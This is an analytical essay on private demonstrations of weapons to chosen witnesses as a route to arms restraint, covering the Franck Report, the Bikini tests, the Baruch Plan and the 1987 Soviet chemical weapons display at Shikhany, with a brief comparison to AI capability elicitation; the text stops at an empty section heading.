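# Private demonstrations of dangerous technologies as a basis for arms restraint

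## What a private demonstration is and what it can prove

On August 17, 1988, Soviet scientists measured the force of an underground nuclear explosion that the United States set off for them at its Nevada test site. The explosion's only purpose was to test the measuring methods, as an American official explained beforehand in the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*.

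A private demonstration is a display of a dangerous capability to chosen witnesses rather than the public. The host is the party that shows the capability, and a witness is an outsider whom the host invites to see or measure it. Since 1945, governments, and occasionally scientists acting on their own, have proposed or staged such displays of nuclear devices, chemical munitions, laboratories, missiles and, most recently, AI systems. They hoped that what the witnesses saw would lead to restraint, which here means a limit that a state accepts, by treaty or by its own decision, on building, testing, deploying or using a weapon.

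A demonstration is private if access to it is restricted, though how confidential it is varies from case to case. The Nevada explosion was public knowledge. Newspapers described the preparations, and the White House issued a statement on the day of the test (Reagan Library, 1988). Seismologists far from the site could also record the tremors, but the invited Soviet team were the only outsiders who could run instruments on the test site, close to the buried device.

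Anyone can learn from what a state shows in a public test or a public release of evidence. In 1983, for example, the United States revealed its intercepts of Soviet air defense radio after the downing of a Korean airliner. *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, by the political scientists Green and Long (2017), discusses that case. It also gives an example of a leak, which the state does not choose to make. A spy ring disclosed to Moscow that the United States had succeeded in tracking Soviet missile submarines. In an intelligence briefing, officials describe a weapon to a foreign government and ask it to trust them, whereas the witness to a private demonstration sees the weapon itself. The witness comes by invitation and usually sees what the host has picked, unlike a routine inspector, such as one from the International Atomic Energy Agency visiting a civilian nuclear plant, who comes by right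 and under standing rules. The line between demonstration and inspection is blurred where a treaty obliges a state to exhibit a weapon.

### Three kinds of demonstration

In a capability display, the host tries to prove that a weapon or technology exists and works. In an absence display, it tries to prove that it lacks a capability others suspect it has, or that the capability is weaker than they fear. In a verification trial, the parties test a method of checking compliance. The Nevada explosion was a verification trial, since nobody doubted that the United States had nuclear weapons. The open question was whether outsiders could measure an explosion on site without learning either side's military secrets, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Monitors Soviet A-Test* put it when the Soviet Union returned the invitation a month later.

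The hardest of these demonstrations is showing that a weapon is absent. One working specimen proves that a weapon exists, but an empty room proves only that the weapon is not in that room at that time, and the witness cannot rule out that it is in another building.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is the standard case, and *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines it at length. Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. American analysts nonetheless concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that the programs continued. They had almost no direct evidence, but Iraq had hidden its nuclear program before the war and most of its biological program for years afterwards, so they did not expect to find any even if the programs continued.

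### What a witness should believe

The witness also has reason for caution because the host usually gains from being believed. A state that wants to deter an enemy or win a concession has a motive to stage a convincing demonstration whether or not it is genuine, so the host's eagerness is no evidence that it is. Mahnken adds in *Selective Disclosure* that states also disclose weapons to provoke rivals into spending money on countermeasures against weapons they only half understand.

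Expertise is of limited help to a witness. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships in the Cold War looked invincible because their designers crowded missiles, guns and antennae onto the upper decks. American ships carried their missiles inside the hull and looked unimpressive, although they outclassed the Soviet ships on the measures that count in battle. Hosts also have an interest in how others interpret a genuine result. After the second joint explosion of 1988, the White House declared that the experiments had shown that the measuring method Washington already preferred was effective (Reagan Library, 1988).

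Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the problem exact. Write *p* for the witness's belief beforehand that the capability is real, *a* for the chance of a convincing show if it is real, and *b* for the chance of a convincing show if it is fake. After a convincing show the witness should believe that the capability is real with probability

*pa* / [*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*].

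In an invented case, *p* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.9. If the chance that a fake would convince is *b* = 0.1, belief rises to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79. If *b* = 0.5, belief rises only to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.35), or about 0.44, so the witness should still think the capability is probably not real. If *b* = 0.9, the demonstration provides no evidence and belief stays at 0.3. The three cases differ only in how hard the demonstration would have been to fake, and a witness can make faking harder by bringing instruments, choosing the specimen or taking a sample home.

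The same rule shows why absence displays are weak evidence unless the search is thorough. Suppose the witness thinks there is a 0.3 probability that a forbidden program exists, and a visit to a few buildings would have a 0.2 chance of finding it if it does. Finding nothing lowers the witness's probability to about 0.26. If the search had a 0.9 chance of success, finding nothing would lower it to about 0.04. Further visits to places the host chooses may add very little, because a host with something to hide would choose the clean ones.

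With an AI system, the counterpart of the search is elicitation, which means the prompting, tools and effort testers use to bring out what the system can do. A poor result may mean that the system lacks the ability or that the testers failed to draw it out.

Some scholars conclude that inspectors could never have proved that Iraq had no hidden weapons, but Coe and Vaynman argue that enough inspectors with permanent access to every possible site would have satisfied Washington. They add that the Iraq Survey Group, the team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, did prove it, at modest cost. In their account, Iraq refused such access for a reason unrelated to hidden weapons.

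### What the host loses by showing

A demonstration can give away the host's design secrets, lose it the advantage of surprise, or reveal a weakness on the witness's side that the host could have exploited and the witness can now repair. In Iraq, disclosure risked Saddam Hussein's safety. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing weapons programs and guarding him, and his palaces were large enough to hide a laboratory, so inspectors could not rule out weapons without learning how to reach him. At the time, the United States was helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams.

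Coe and Vaynman generalize this into what they call the transparency–security trade-off. In their model one state could arm in secret, and the other could monitor it or respond with war, sanctions or arms of its own. Suppose first that they want a deal without inspections, so that the monitoring state relies on its own intelligence. The deal can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*W* − *V*) − *k*.

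Here *k* is the cost of one attempt to arm, λ is the chance that it succeeds, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches a failed attempt. *S* is the joint gain from keeping the deal, *W* is what a cheater can expect once armed, and *V* is what the cheater gets if the deal collapses. Both sides give the next period a weight of δ < 1. The left side of the condition is the most a cheater can lose by cheating, given that a successful attempt always becomes known and a failed one is caught with chance τ. The right side is the temptation to cheat. The smallest τ that satisfies the condition is the transparency requirement.

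If intelligence alone falls short of that level, the arming state can raise τ by admitting inspectors. But the security requirement sets a ceiling on τ, above which the monitoring state would do better to use what it has learned to attack or counter-arm than to keep the bargain. A deal with inspections is possible only if the required transparency is at or below that ceiling. Coe and Vaynman also conclude that if openness carried no military risk, the two sides could always make a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, because monitoring could be as close as they liked. They therefore see the military risk of disclosure, more than distrust itself, as the obstacle to arms control.

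A private demonstration faces the same two limits on a smaller scale. It convinces nobody if it shows too little, and full access may reveal enough for the witness to plan an attack. Negotiators can sometimes reduce the problem by designing inspections that reveal less. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted missiles made there. Verification trials matter because a method that works and reveals little reduces what each later inspection gives away.

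Coe and Vaynman's evidence is historical and qualitative, and it is hard to judge how severe a trade-off was independently of the outcome it is supposed to explain. Officials who dislike a deal for other reasons can also cite secrecy as a reason to oppose it. In the missile talks, Soviet political leaders dropped their opposition to inspection after they came to think that their own military resisted it mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

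### Whether to conceal or reveal

Coe and Vaynman assume that a state has already revealed any fact it would gain by revealing, so they set such facts aside. Green and Long consider cases where the choice to reveal is harder. A new tank still works after the enemy learns of it, but some capabilities work only while they stay secret. A state that conceals such a capability gets no political benefit from it. If the state merely announces the capability, the rival will probably not believe it. If it proves the capability exists, the rival may find a countermeasure, and the capability would then lose both its military and its political value.

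States still reveal such things at times. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, find that a state is more likely to do so when it could replace the capability with another and when its rival's ability to respond is in doubt. They study peacetime competition and deterrence, not arms limits, but their finding implies that a host will most readily show what it can spare. What a witness sees may therefore be a poor guide to the best the host has.

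Green and Long also describe a way to avoid the choice, at least for a while, by showing the effect and hiding the mechanism. They believe the United States did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviet Union know that the technology worked while feeding it false technical detail. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet countermeasure. The evidence for the deception is weaker and comes largely from a man who helped run it. Holmes suggests a similar approach without the deceit, in which a navy would convince others that it can hit ships at a given distance but keep the missile's technical data secret.

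Hiding the mechanism is attractive to a host because it protects the host's secrets, but it also makes the demonstration easier to fake, which is a problem for a witness. In the example above, it may raise *b* from 0.1 towards 0.5.

### Technologies with civilian twins

How much a witness must see depends on the technology. Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, and Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that two features of this dual use matter. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the military use from the civilian one. Integration is how widely the technology is used across a country's armed forces and economy, and so how much else an inspector would learn. They studied twenty-four technologies, some at more than one stage of development, for a total of twenty-nine cases.

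| | Few uses, kept apart | Many uses, widely spread |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell from civilian versions** | Long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites (2 cases). Few obstacles to agreement. | Warships, aircraft, artillery (16 cases). Inspection is risky, but states need less of it. |
| **Hard to tell from civilian versions** | Nuclear fuel production, chemical weapons (6 cases). States need close inspection and can often tolerate it. | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, satellites since 1970 (among 5 cases). The "dead zone". |

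In the dead zone, a witness would need to see a great deal that the host could not safely show. Vaynman and Volpe found only one agreement there, the Biological Weapons Convention, and they consider its verification badly flawed. They expected military AI to fall in the dead zone too, and suggested that states might do better to regulate behavior than possession.

Five cases are a small sample, and whether a technology can be limited may change over time. The superpowers failed to agree on a freeze of ballistic missiles in 1964 but agreed on limits in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe credit a change in the rockets. Military missiles went into silos while space launchers grew larger and stayed above ground, so the two no longer looked alike. Which explanation is right affects what a verification trial can achieve. If better instruments were enough, a trial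 that proves a new instrument could open the way to a treaty, but trials will achieve less if the technology itself had to change.

### From display to restraint

For a private demonstration to end in restraint, roughly the following has to happen.

1. The host shows something, and the witness can check enough of it to tell a real display from a fake.
2. The witness comes to believe what the host wanted to prove.
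3. The witness persuades the people at home who decide.
4. Those people conclude that a limit serves them better than a countermeasure, a copy or an attack.
5. The states agree on terms that each can check, or one state limits itself.

Witnesses have a harder time convincing people at home when they must keep what they saw secret. Green and Long describe classified American war games in which many players lack clearance for the most secret programs and have to trust that these exist and will work. They argue that such players learn little about how to fit the weapons into a plan. A foreign minister is not much better placed if a returning witness can say that the technology was impressive but not why.

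A demonstration can also fail to produce restraint after everyone is convinced. A capability display proves that a technology can be built, which may encourage a government that was unsure whether to try to build its own. *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020) debates the spread of technology as a problem for Green and Long's argument. A convinced rival may instead repair its weakness, as the Soviet Union did once it knew that the Americans could follow its submarines. A successful absence display may reveal weakness. British governments between the world wars resisted inspection partly because it would have exposed how far their stocks of war material had dwindled.

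Even where restraint followed a display, the display may not have caused it. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) traces some arms control to the uncertainty that comes with new leaders or unrest at home, and a new leader may both invite witnesses and sign treaties. *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, credits the comparison of methods at the 1988 explosions with making it possible for a treaty limiting the size of nuclear tests to enter into force in 1990. But the two governments had agreed on the experiment for this purpose at their Washington summit in December 1987, so they already wanted the treaty when they invited the witnesses.

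## The atomic bomb: the demonstration proposed in 1945 and the tests watched in 1946

In June 1945, five weeks before the first atomic explosion, a group of scientists in Chicago proposed that the United States show the bomb to other countries before using it in war. They worked at the Metallurgical Laboratory, part of the Manhattan Project, the secret American program to build the weapon. Their work on the bomb was largely over, and some of them had begun to think about the years after the war. *The Franck Report* by Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), a secret memorandum dated June 11, set out the views of a seven-member committee led by James Franck, a refugee physicist from Germany.

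### The Chicago scientists' argument

The committee believed that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for more than a few years. British scientists knew as much as the Americans, apart from certain engineering processes, and Soviet scientists had understood the basic facts in 1940. Washington could not corner the uranium supply either, because the Soviet Union had a fifth of the world's land and was unlikely to lack deposits. Franck and colleagues guessed that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American lead, which proved about right when the Soviet Union exploded its first bomb in August 1949.

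The committee also did not think that a bigger stockpile would keep the United States safe. A rival that feared being outgunned might strike first, and the country was vulnerable because its industry and population were concentrated in a few large cities. Without an international agreement, the only protection the committee could think of was to spread them across the country.

Every great power had cities to lose, so the committee concluded that other governments also wanted an agreement and that only distrust stood in the way. The whole proposal depends on this premise, which is its weakest. A government may dread atomic war and still prefer its own bombs to a rival's promise. The committee had no evidence about Soviet intentions, only the belief that the Soviet government would also fear losing its cities.

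If distrust was the obstacle, how the world first learned of the bomb mattered a great deal. A country that built such a weapon in secret and dropped it without warning would struggle to persuade anyone that it wanted the weapon abolished. The committee therefore suggested exploding a bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of all the United Nations, then the name of the alliance against Germany and Japan. America could tell them, "You see what weapon we had but did not use", and offer to give it up under joint supervision.

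This would have been a capability display, proving that the bomb worked, but it would also have shown restraint in the middle of a war. A government that holds back a usable weapon while its own soldiers are dying gives more believable evidence of peaceful intentions than one that only states them, because a statement requires no sacrifice.

The committee proposed the demonstration to promote international control of atomic weapons after the war. It did not rule out bombing Japan later if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum. It also sketched how control might work. International agents stationed at the mines could ration uranium ore so that no country had enough for a bomb. With more trust between governments, inspectors could instead track every pound of uranium, and producers could dilute the purified material so that it would run a power plant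 but not explode.

If control looked unlikely, the committee advised instead that the United States delay both demonstrating and using the bomb for as long as possible. It warned that an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration. American plants were about to move from scarce uranium-235 to far more plentiful materials, which would yield a substantial stockpile in five or six years. Until then, the United States would benefit if rivals had to work "on the basis of guesswork". The committee admitted that delay also carried risks, because leaks could start the race anyway and long secrecy would feed distrust. Soviet spies had already penetrated the Manhattan Project. The case for a demonstration therefore depended on how likely an agreement was, which the committee never quantified.

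### The Scientific Panel's reply

The laboratory's director, Arthur Compton, passed the memorandum to Secretary of War Henry Stimson on June 12. Stimson asked for the opinion of the Scientific Panel, which advised the Interim Committee, his group on atomic policy. The panel's four physicists were Compton himself, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi. They replied on June 16, in *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), that they could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

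The Chicago committee had asked about a demonstration for the allied governments, but the panel made the Japanese government the audience instead, as von Hippel and Yoshida (2016) point out in *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power*. This changed the measure of success from a treaty to surrender.

The panel noted that those who wanted a demonstration hoped to outlaw the weapon and feared that using it would weaken America's position in later negotiations. It sided with other colleagues, who cared more about preventing war than about eliminating one weapon and who believed that military use would improve international prospects, but it gave no reasons for that belief. The panel also wanted the government to tell Britain, Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it and to ask for their suggestions on cooperation. This courtesy might have been useful, but it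 would not have included a demonstration.

There were also three practical objections to a demonstration: the bomb might fail, there were too few bombs to spare, and the observers might not be impressed. These objections are not all equally strong against the original idea.

A bomb that failed over Japan after a public warning could have stiffened Japanese resistance, whereas a failure in front of allied delegates would have been embarrassing but the engineers could have tried again. After the successful test in New Mexico on July 16, they had good reason to expect the plutonium design to work, though as late as 1946 Oppenheimer warned President Truman that a bomb of this design had some chance of being a dud.

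The scarcity of bombs was a serious objection to a demonstration during the war, since a bomb exploded on an island was one fewer to use against Japan. It mattered much less in peacetime. The United States had only about ten bombs in the summer of 1946 and used two of them on target ships, according to Wellerstein's *Operation Crossroads at 70* (2016). But the committee could not avoid the objection by waiting for peace, because holding back the bomb would have impressed other governments mainly while there was still an enemy to use it against.

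The third objection applies about as strongly to the Chicago proposal as to a demonstration for Japan. Von Hippel and Yoshida consider a night explosion over Tokyo Bay. The fireball would have been brightest after about a second and a half and would have faded to a tenth of that brightness by eight seconds. Few officials would have happened to see it, and it would have left no lasting mark. A blast over a forest would at least have felled and burned trees across an area three kilometers wide. Delegates invited to a barren island would have been watching for the explosion, but they would have seen very little destroyed.

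### Two explosions at Bikini

In July 1946, the United States exploded atomic bombs in front of foreign representatives at Bikini, a remote atoll in the Marshall Islands. These tests, called Operation Crossroads, are the nearest thing to a trial of the Chicago idea, although they had other origins. Army Air Force leaders were arguing that the bomb had made fleets obsolete, and the Navy wanted to find out what the bomb did to warships. Foreign officials were "somewhat of an afterthought", according to the National WWII Museum's *Operation Crossroads*. Bikini was also inhabited, not barren. The Navy moved 167 islanders off it, and later tests left it virtually uninhabitable.

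The most important difference was that the Bikini tests came after Hiroshima. The observers already knew that the bomb worked, and the United States could no longer claim to have held back from using it. Crossroads could therefore test whether an explosion impresses invited observers, but not whether such restraint wins their trust.

Operation Crossroads was also hardly private. The Institute for Science and International Security (2025) counts 168 journalists, and radio stations carried the first explosion live. The official guests had their own ship, the USS Panamint, and some access that the public lacked. According to the National Security Archive's *Operation Crossroads 70 Years Later* (2016), there were 22 of them, two from each of the eleven countries then discussing the control of atomic energy in a new United Nations commission. The Soviet Union sent Simon Alexandrov, a mining expert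 in charge of uranium for its bomb project, and the physicist Mikhail Meshcheryakov. Wellerstein adds that a third Soviet visitor came as a reporter for a naval periodical.

The guests attended lectures on bomb physics, watched the explosions from a safe distance and then inspected the damaged ships. Alexandrov brought a film camera with telephoto lenses. The Navy withheld the information that would have let the guests judge the weapon. This included the exact point of the burst, the layout of the target ships, the heat and pressure of the blast and the bomb's efficiency, according to Time's *Army Navy Test for Mankind*.

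The first shot, Able, exploded in the air on July 1 with the force of 23,000 tons of TNT. The bomb missed its target by 1,500 to 2,000 feet. It sank five ships and damaged about forty others, but an American colonel about twenty miles away could barely feel the heat or the blast. Time reported that Alexandrov pointed at the cloud, shrugged and said "Not so much."

The other guests were divided. An unsigned American memorandum in the National Security Archive records their reactions by country. Air Vice-Marshal Stedman of Canada saw roughly what he had expected. He regretted the talk that belittled it, because he thought fear of the bomb was pushing nations to cooperate. Frank Beswick, a British member of parliament, worried that the public would become blasé. Bertrand Goldschmidt of the French atomic commission was bored and asked to leave, but his superiors told him to stay for the sake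 of appearances.

Baker, an underwater explosion on July 25, threw up a column of about a million tons of water. A British visitor writing in The Spectator (1946) had found the first shot an anticlimax after all the publicity, but thought the second was worth the long journey for the spectacle alone. Nine ships eventually sank. The worst damage came from radiation, which observers could not see. Four days after the explosion, inspection parties still could not safely stay at the center of the target area long enough to do useful work. Every pig aboard the target ships died within a month.

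American officials understood the bomb's effects far better than their foreign guests did. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's board of evaluators at Bikini reported in a top secret message that radiation from Able alone would have killed the crews of all ships within a mile. On the night after Baker, Alexandrov, a Soviet observer, told Paul Galtsoff, a Russian-born American biologist on the Panamint, that the tests were a show to frighten the Soviets and had failed because only a few ships had sunk. Galtsoff recorded the conversation in his diary, and the National Security Archive's *Interview with Dr Paul S Galtsoff* (1946) contains his account. Before the tests, the Federation of American Scientists had warned against judging the bomb by the number of ships sunk, because the zone of total destruction might contain only one or two ships, while the same bomb would do far more harm in a city.

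The navy, which ran the 1946 tests, had an interest in making the bomb look survivable, whereas the host of a demonstration is usually suspected of exaggerating. Manhattan Project observers were amused to hear naval officers, including the commander, Admiral William Blandy, play down the damage by pointing out that most of the ships were still afloat.

It is hard to know how far Alexandrov meant what he said, and Galtsoff suspected a bluff. But the reports sent home are consistent with his remarks. Officials in Moscow used the two observers' accounts to write a memorandum for the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, which recorded "general disappointment with the results" of the first explosion. Meshcheryakov also wrote a 110-page report for Lavrenti Beria, the head of the Soviet bomb project, who summarized it for Stalin. Russia has not released the full report, so what Stalin learned about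 radiation remains uncertain.

The Americans also watched their foreign guests and learned from them. Several officers with intelligence backgrounds sailed on the Panamint, and one was assigned to look after the foreigners. American intelligence inferred from remarks Alexandrov made at Bikini that the Soviet Union lacked workable high-grade uranium deposits.

The clearest known use of what a Soviet witness saw at Bikini was to confirm, three years later, that a Soviet bomb had worked. Beria had insisted that his scientists copy the Nagasaki design for their first test, on August 29, 1949. Right after the explosion he reportedly telephoned Meshcheryakov, who had been at Bikini, to ask whether it had looked like the American one, and he told Stalin of the success only after hearing that it had.

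When Alexandrov landed in San Francisco in 1946, he announced that the Soviet Union was preparing its own test and would very likely invite members of the United Nations, Time reported. He denied it the next day, according to Galtsoff, who had translated the statement for him. The Soviet Union carried out its 1949 test under tight security, and American aircraft picked up evidence of it. The United States did not invite Soviet observers to another nuclear test until the late 1980s.

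### The Baruch Plan

The United States had already proposed international control of atomic energy when the ships sailed. Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on June 14. Truman had moved the first shot, Able, from May 15 to July 1 to avoid a clash with the United Nations talks, so it took place seventeen days after the proposal. Under the plan, an international authority would control atomic energy from the mine onwards and send out inspectors. Violators would face automatic punishment, which no country could escape by using its veto in the Security Council. The United States would destroy its own stockpile once the authority could ensure that no other state was able to build a bomb, as the Carnegie Endowment (2005) summarizes the terms.

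The Soviet delegates proposed the reverse order, with a ban on atomic weapons first, after which Moscow would join a control scheme under the Security Council, where it had a veto. Nuremberg Media's *Baruch Plan on Nuclear Arms Control Presented to UN* (2021), an account sympathetic to the Soviet position, adds that Moscow would not admit inspectors while only the Americans had the bomb.

On the Panamint, the two Soviet observers bluntly told their hosts that they rejected Baruch's plan because it left the United States too powerful. When an American reminded them of the promise to destroy the bombs, they replied, "But we don't believe you." Nothing they had watched could have settled that doubt, because an explosion proves that a government has a weapon but not that it will give the weapon up.

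Americans disagreed about how the tests would affect the talks. James Conant, the president of Harvard and a wartime science adviser, argued that the Russians were more likely to agree if the United States stayed strong and kept making bombs. Senator Scott Lucas feared that a "grandiose display" would raise tensions, and the Canadian Pugwash Group's *Fashioning Fission* holds that little could have ended hopes of control faster. Alexandrov took offense because he thought the ship had called at Guam and other island bases purely to advertise American might. But he said he rejected the plan because it would leave the Americans with all the factories, materials and experience, and it would have done so even without the Bikini tests.

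The UN commission approved the plan on December 31, 1946, with the Soviet Union abstaining. By early 1947 the plan had no real chance of taking effect, according to *International Control*, a history from the US Energy Department's OSTI.

### Why control failed

One explanation is that using the bomb without warning ruined the trust an agreement needed, as the Chicago committee had predicted. Jacobs (2022) writes in *Learning the Wrong Lessons from Hiroshima* that the bombings shocked the world. The Russians whom The Spectator's visitor met at Bikini admitted to an iron curtain but complained of an Anglo-American "uranium curtain", and he thought wartime secrecy towards an ally was partly to blame for their suspicion. A demonstration in the summer of 1945 would have removed some of that grievance, but not the years of secrecy before it.

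The dates are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, Stalin signed the order for an all-out effort on August 20, 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. But Soviet delegates who watched a demonstration in the desert would also have reported home that the bomb worked. Franck and his colleagues had themselves expected an arms race to follow any demonstration that did not immediately lead to an agreement.

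Others blame the plan's terms for the Soviet refusal. Baruch had taken most of his plan from an earlier American study, the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which deliberately omitted punishment and the veto. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, he added provisions on both, and the Soviet Union insisted on keeping its veto. Gentler terms might have made refusal more awkward, but they would not have answered the complaint made on the Panamint, which applies to any plan under which the United States disarms last. Washington would not disarm first because it was sending its army home while Soviet troops remained in Europe. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between openness and security was at its harshest here, because inspectors would have entered a country without the bomb while its chief rival still had one.

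The best-supported explanation is that Stalin meant to have a bomb whatever the commission decided. He had ordered the work ten months before Baruch spoke, and it continued throughout the talks. According to the introduction to the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, papers from Stalin's files show that he and Molotov followed the negotiations closely, but they did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. If that is right, the committee's premise of a shared desire for agreement was wrong, at least by 1946. It could still have been true in June 1945, before Hiroshima, but later events cannot settle whether it was.

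Von Hippel and Yoshida doubt that holding the bomb back, demonstrating it to the allies and offering international control would have prevented the arms race, given Stalin's paranoia. They also suggest that a bomb exploded over empty ground might not have created as strong a taboo against nuclear weapons as the destruction of two cities did.

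## Soviet chemical weapons shown at Shikhany in 1987

In October 1987 the Soviet government, which had refused to admit inspectors under the Baruch Plan four decades earlier, opened a secret weapons site at Shikhany to foreign diplomats. Until that April it had denied having any chemical weapons. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, then said in Prague that his country had stopped making them, kept none abroad and was building a plant to destroy its stocks. According to SIPRI's *Yearbook 1988*, published by a Swedish peace research institute, this was the first official public admission since 1938 that the country had such weapons.

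In 1987, forty states were negotiating a complete ban on chemical weapons at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. They had worked on a joint draft since 1984 but disagreed about inspection. The United States wanted inspectors to be able to visit suspect sites at short notice, with no right of refusal, and the Soviet Union had long resisted this. On August 6, 1987, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, invited the negotiators to see chemical munitions at Shikhany, a military proving ground near the Volga. Lieutenant-General Anatoly Kuntsevich, a Defense Ministry expert, later explained that other delegations had complained of Soviet secrecy. "We decided to invite you to show we have nothing to hide," he told the visitors, according to NZPA-AFP's *Display of Soviet chemical weapons*.

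### Two days on the Volga

More than 130 people from 45 states visited Shikhany on October 3 and 4, a month after American congressmen had toured a disputed radar station at Krasnoyarsk. The site's commander, Major-General Robert Razuvanov, told the visitors they were the first foreigners to enter it. The Soviet delegation in Geneva later described the visit in a Conference on Disarmament working paper, *Information on the presentation at the Shikhany military facility* (1987).

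On the first day the visitors saw 19 types of munition: ten artillery shells and rockets, two missile warheads, six aerial bombs and spray tanks, and a hand grenade. The grenade, the smallest, weighed a quarter of a kilogram and contained the tear gas CS. The larger warhead held 555 kilograms of thickened VX, a nerve agent that kills through the skin. Others contained the nerve agents sarin and soman, or mustard gas and lewisite, which blister the skin. For each munition, the hosts gave the weight, filling, fuse type and how it spread its poison. They also handed out the agents' boiling points, densities and lethal doses, and a method of measuring toxicity that they hoped to see in the treaty.

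On the second day, Soviet specialists destroyed a 250-kilogram sarin bomb. They first drew out some of the liquid and injected it into a rabbit, which died within seconds, according to Stars and Stripes' *Soviets host tour of chemical arms complex* (1987). According to the working paper, the operators then drilled through the casing inside a sealed chamber, and a vacuum pump drew the sarin into a reactor, where it broke down in 30 to 40 minutes at a little over 100°C. A furnace burned the residue at about 1,200°C. Some visitors tested the fit of their gas masks by putting their heads in a chamber of irritant gas, then wore the masks to watch from close by. Others watched on closed-circuit television.

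The rabbit's death proved that the bomb contained something lethal, but not that it was sarin. The working paper does not indicate that visitors chose the bomb or took samples home. But few people doubted that the Soviet Union had sarin, so the hosts had little to gain from faking it. The demonstration was more informative about disposal, but its scope was small. The bomb held 49 kilograms of sarin, about a millionth of the stock that the Soviet government would soon admit to. The mobile equipment could process only nerve agents, so the visitors did not see how mustard gas or lewisite would be destroyed.

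The Soviet hosts alone decided what to show, but they did not keep the event secret. They let in 56 journalists, 20 of them from foreign media, and allowed everyone to film, photograph and record sound along the route. About 350 people attended a press conference in Moscow the next day. Delegates could therefore tell their governments exactly what they had seen.

### What the visitors doubted

One Western military expert joked on seeing the munitions, "Welcome to the archaeological museum." Kuntsevich acknowledged that one spray tank dated from the 1950s. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets See New U.S. Chemical Arms as Threat* reported that Max Friedersdorf, the chief American negotiator, called the munitions standard types of the 1950s and 1960s and added, "We probably did not see their latest models." American officials later said that some of the bombs had fittings for British and American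 aircraft of the Second World War and were apparently copies of Western designs.

The British government told Parliament in December that the munitions shown at Shikhany generally dated from the 1950s but that it had no reason to think Soviet forces had retired them (Hansard 1987). The lack of anything newer made the visitors suspicious. One of them said that if this was the whole arsenal, Soviet research on toxic agents had not advanced in thirty years. Richard Butler, the Australian ambassador, thought instead that the Soviet Union was willing to give up its chemical weapons largely because they were becoming obsolete. His explanation would fit Green and Long's finding that states more readily reveal a capability they can replace.

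Razuvanov initially said that the hosts were showing "practically all types", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Put Chemical Arms on Display*. In the following weeks, Colonel-General Vladimir Pikalov, who commanded the Soviet chemical troops, insisted, "There are no other types in the Soviet Union." A senior Pentagon official replied in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Move Toward Pact to Ban Chemical Arms* that the United States knew of three or four more delivery systems and of other agents. SIPRI compared the display with a 1985 report by American military intelligence and found no landmines, mortar rounds or warheads for longer-range missiles. Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide, tabun and drugs that disorient soldiers were also missing.

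Kuntsevich said the army had destroyed its cyanide weapons without announcing it. This may have been true, but the visitors could not check it, and a government that had destroyed weapons in secret could also have kept some in secret. The American report may have been right about the disorienting drugs. Fedorov, a Russian chemist and environmental campaigner, wrote in *Chemical Weapons in Russia* (1994) that the Soviet military did not retire such agents until the late 1980s. If so, the display left out a weapon that was still in service.

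The visitors also asked how large the Soviet stockpile was. Pikalov said that it roughly matched the American one, and the head of the American delegation immediately claimed that it was six times as large. The Soviet government still said it would declare its stocks 30 days after a treaty took effect, but in December the Foreign Ministry announced that the total did not exceed 50,000 tons of agent. News agencies had been reporting estimates of 510,000 to 612,000 tonnes, which may have included the weight of the munitions. Russia later declared 40,000 tons. If that figure is right, the American delegation had greatly overestimated the stockpile, and the Soviet government could have improved its position by releasing the number in October.

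### The quarrel over binary weapons

The Soviet government also used the visit to object to American plans to produce binary weapons. A binary weapon keeps two less poisonous chemicals apart until it is fired, when they mix to form a nerve agent. Congress had approved production of binary artillery shells, due to start in December 1987, which would end a halt in American chemical weapons production that began in 1969. At the Moscow press conference, Pikalov warned that the program could "torpedo" the Geneva talks. He said the display had proved that the Soviet Union had no special types of chemical weapon that the West lacked. The working paper stated: "There are no binary chemical weapons in the Soviet Army."

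Friedersdorf called it "the height of hypocrisy" to blame the American plans for the lack of a treaty. Pikalov's own exhibition also cast doubt on his claim of parity. The Federation of American Scientists' *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1987) noted that the Soviet Union had chemical warheads for tactical rockets and the United States did not.

Some American officials believed that the Soviet Union would negotiate seriously only under pressure from new American weapons. The federation disagreed and thought Soviet policy had more likely changed because of a general rethinking of military doctrine and secrecy. Gorbachev was making similar concessions on nuclear missiles at the time, which favors the federation's view but does not rule out that the binary program also had some effect.

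### Return visits

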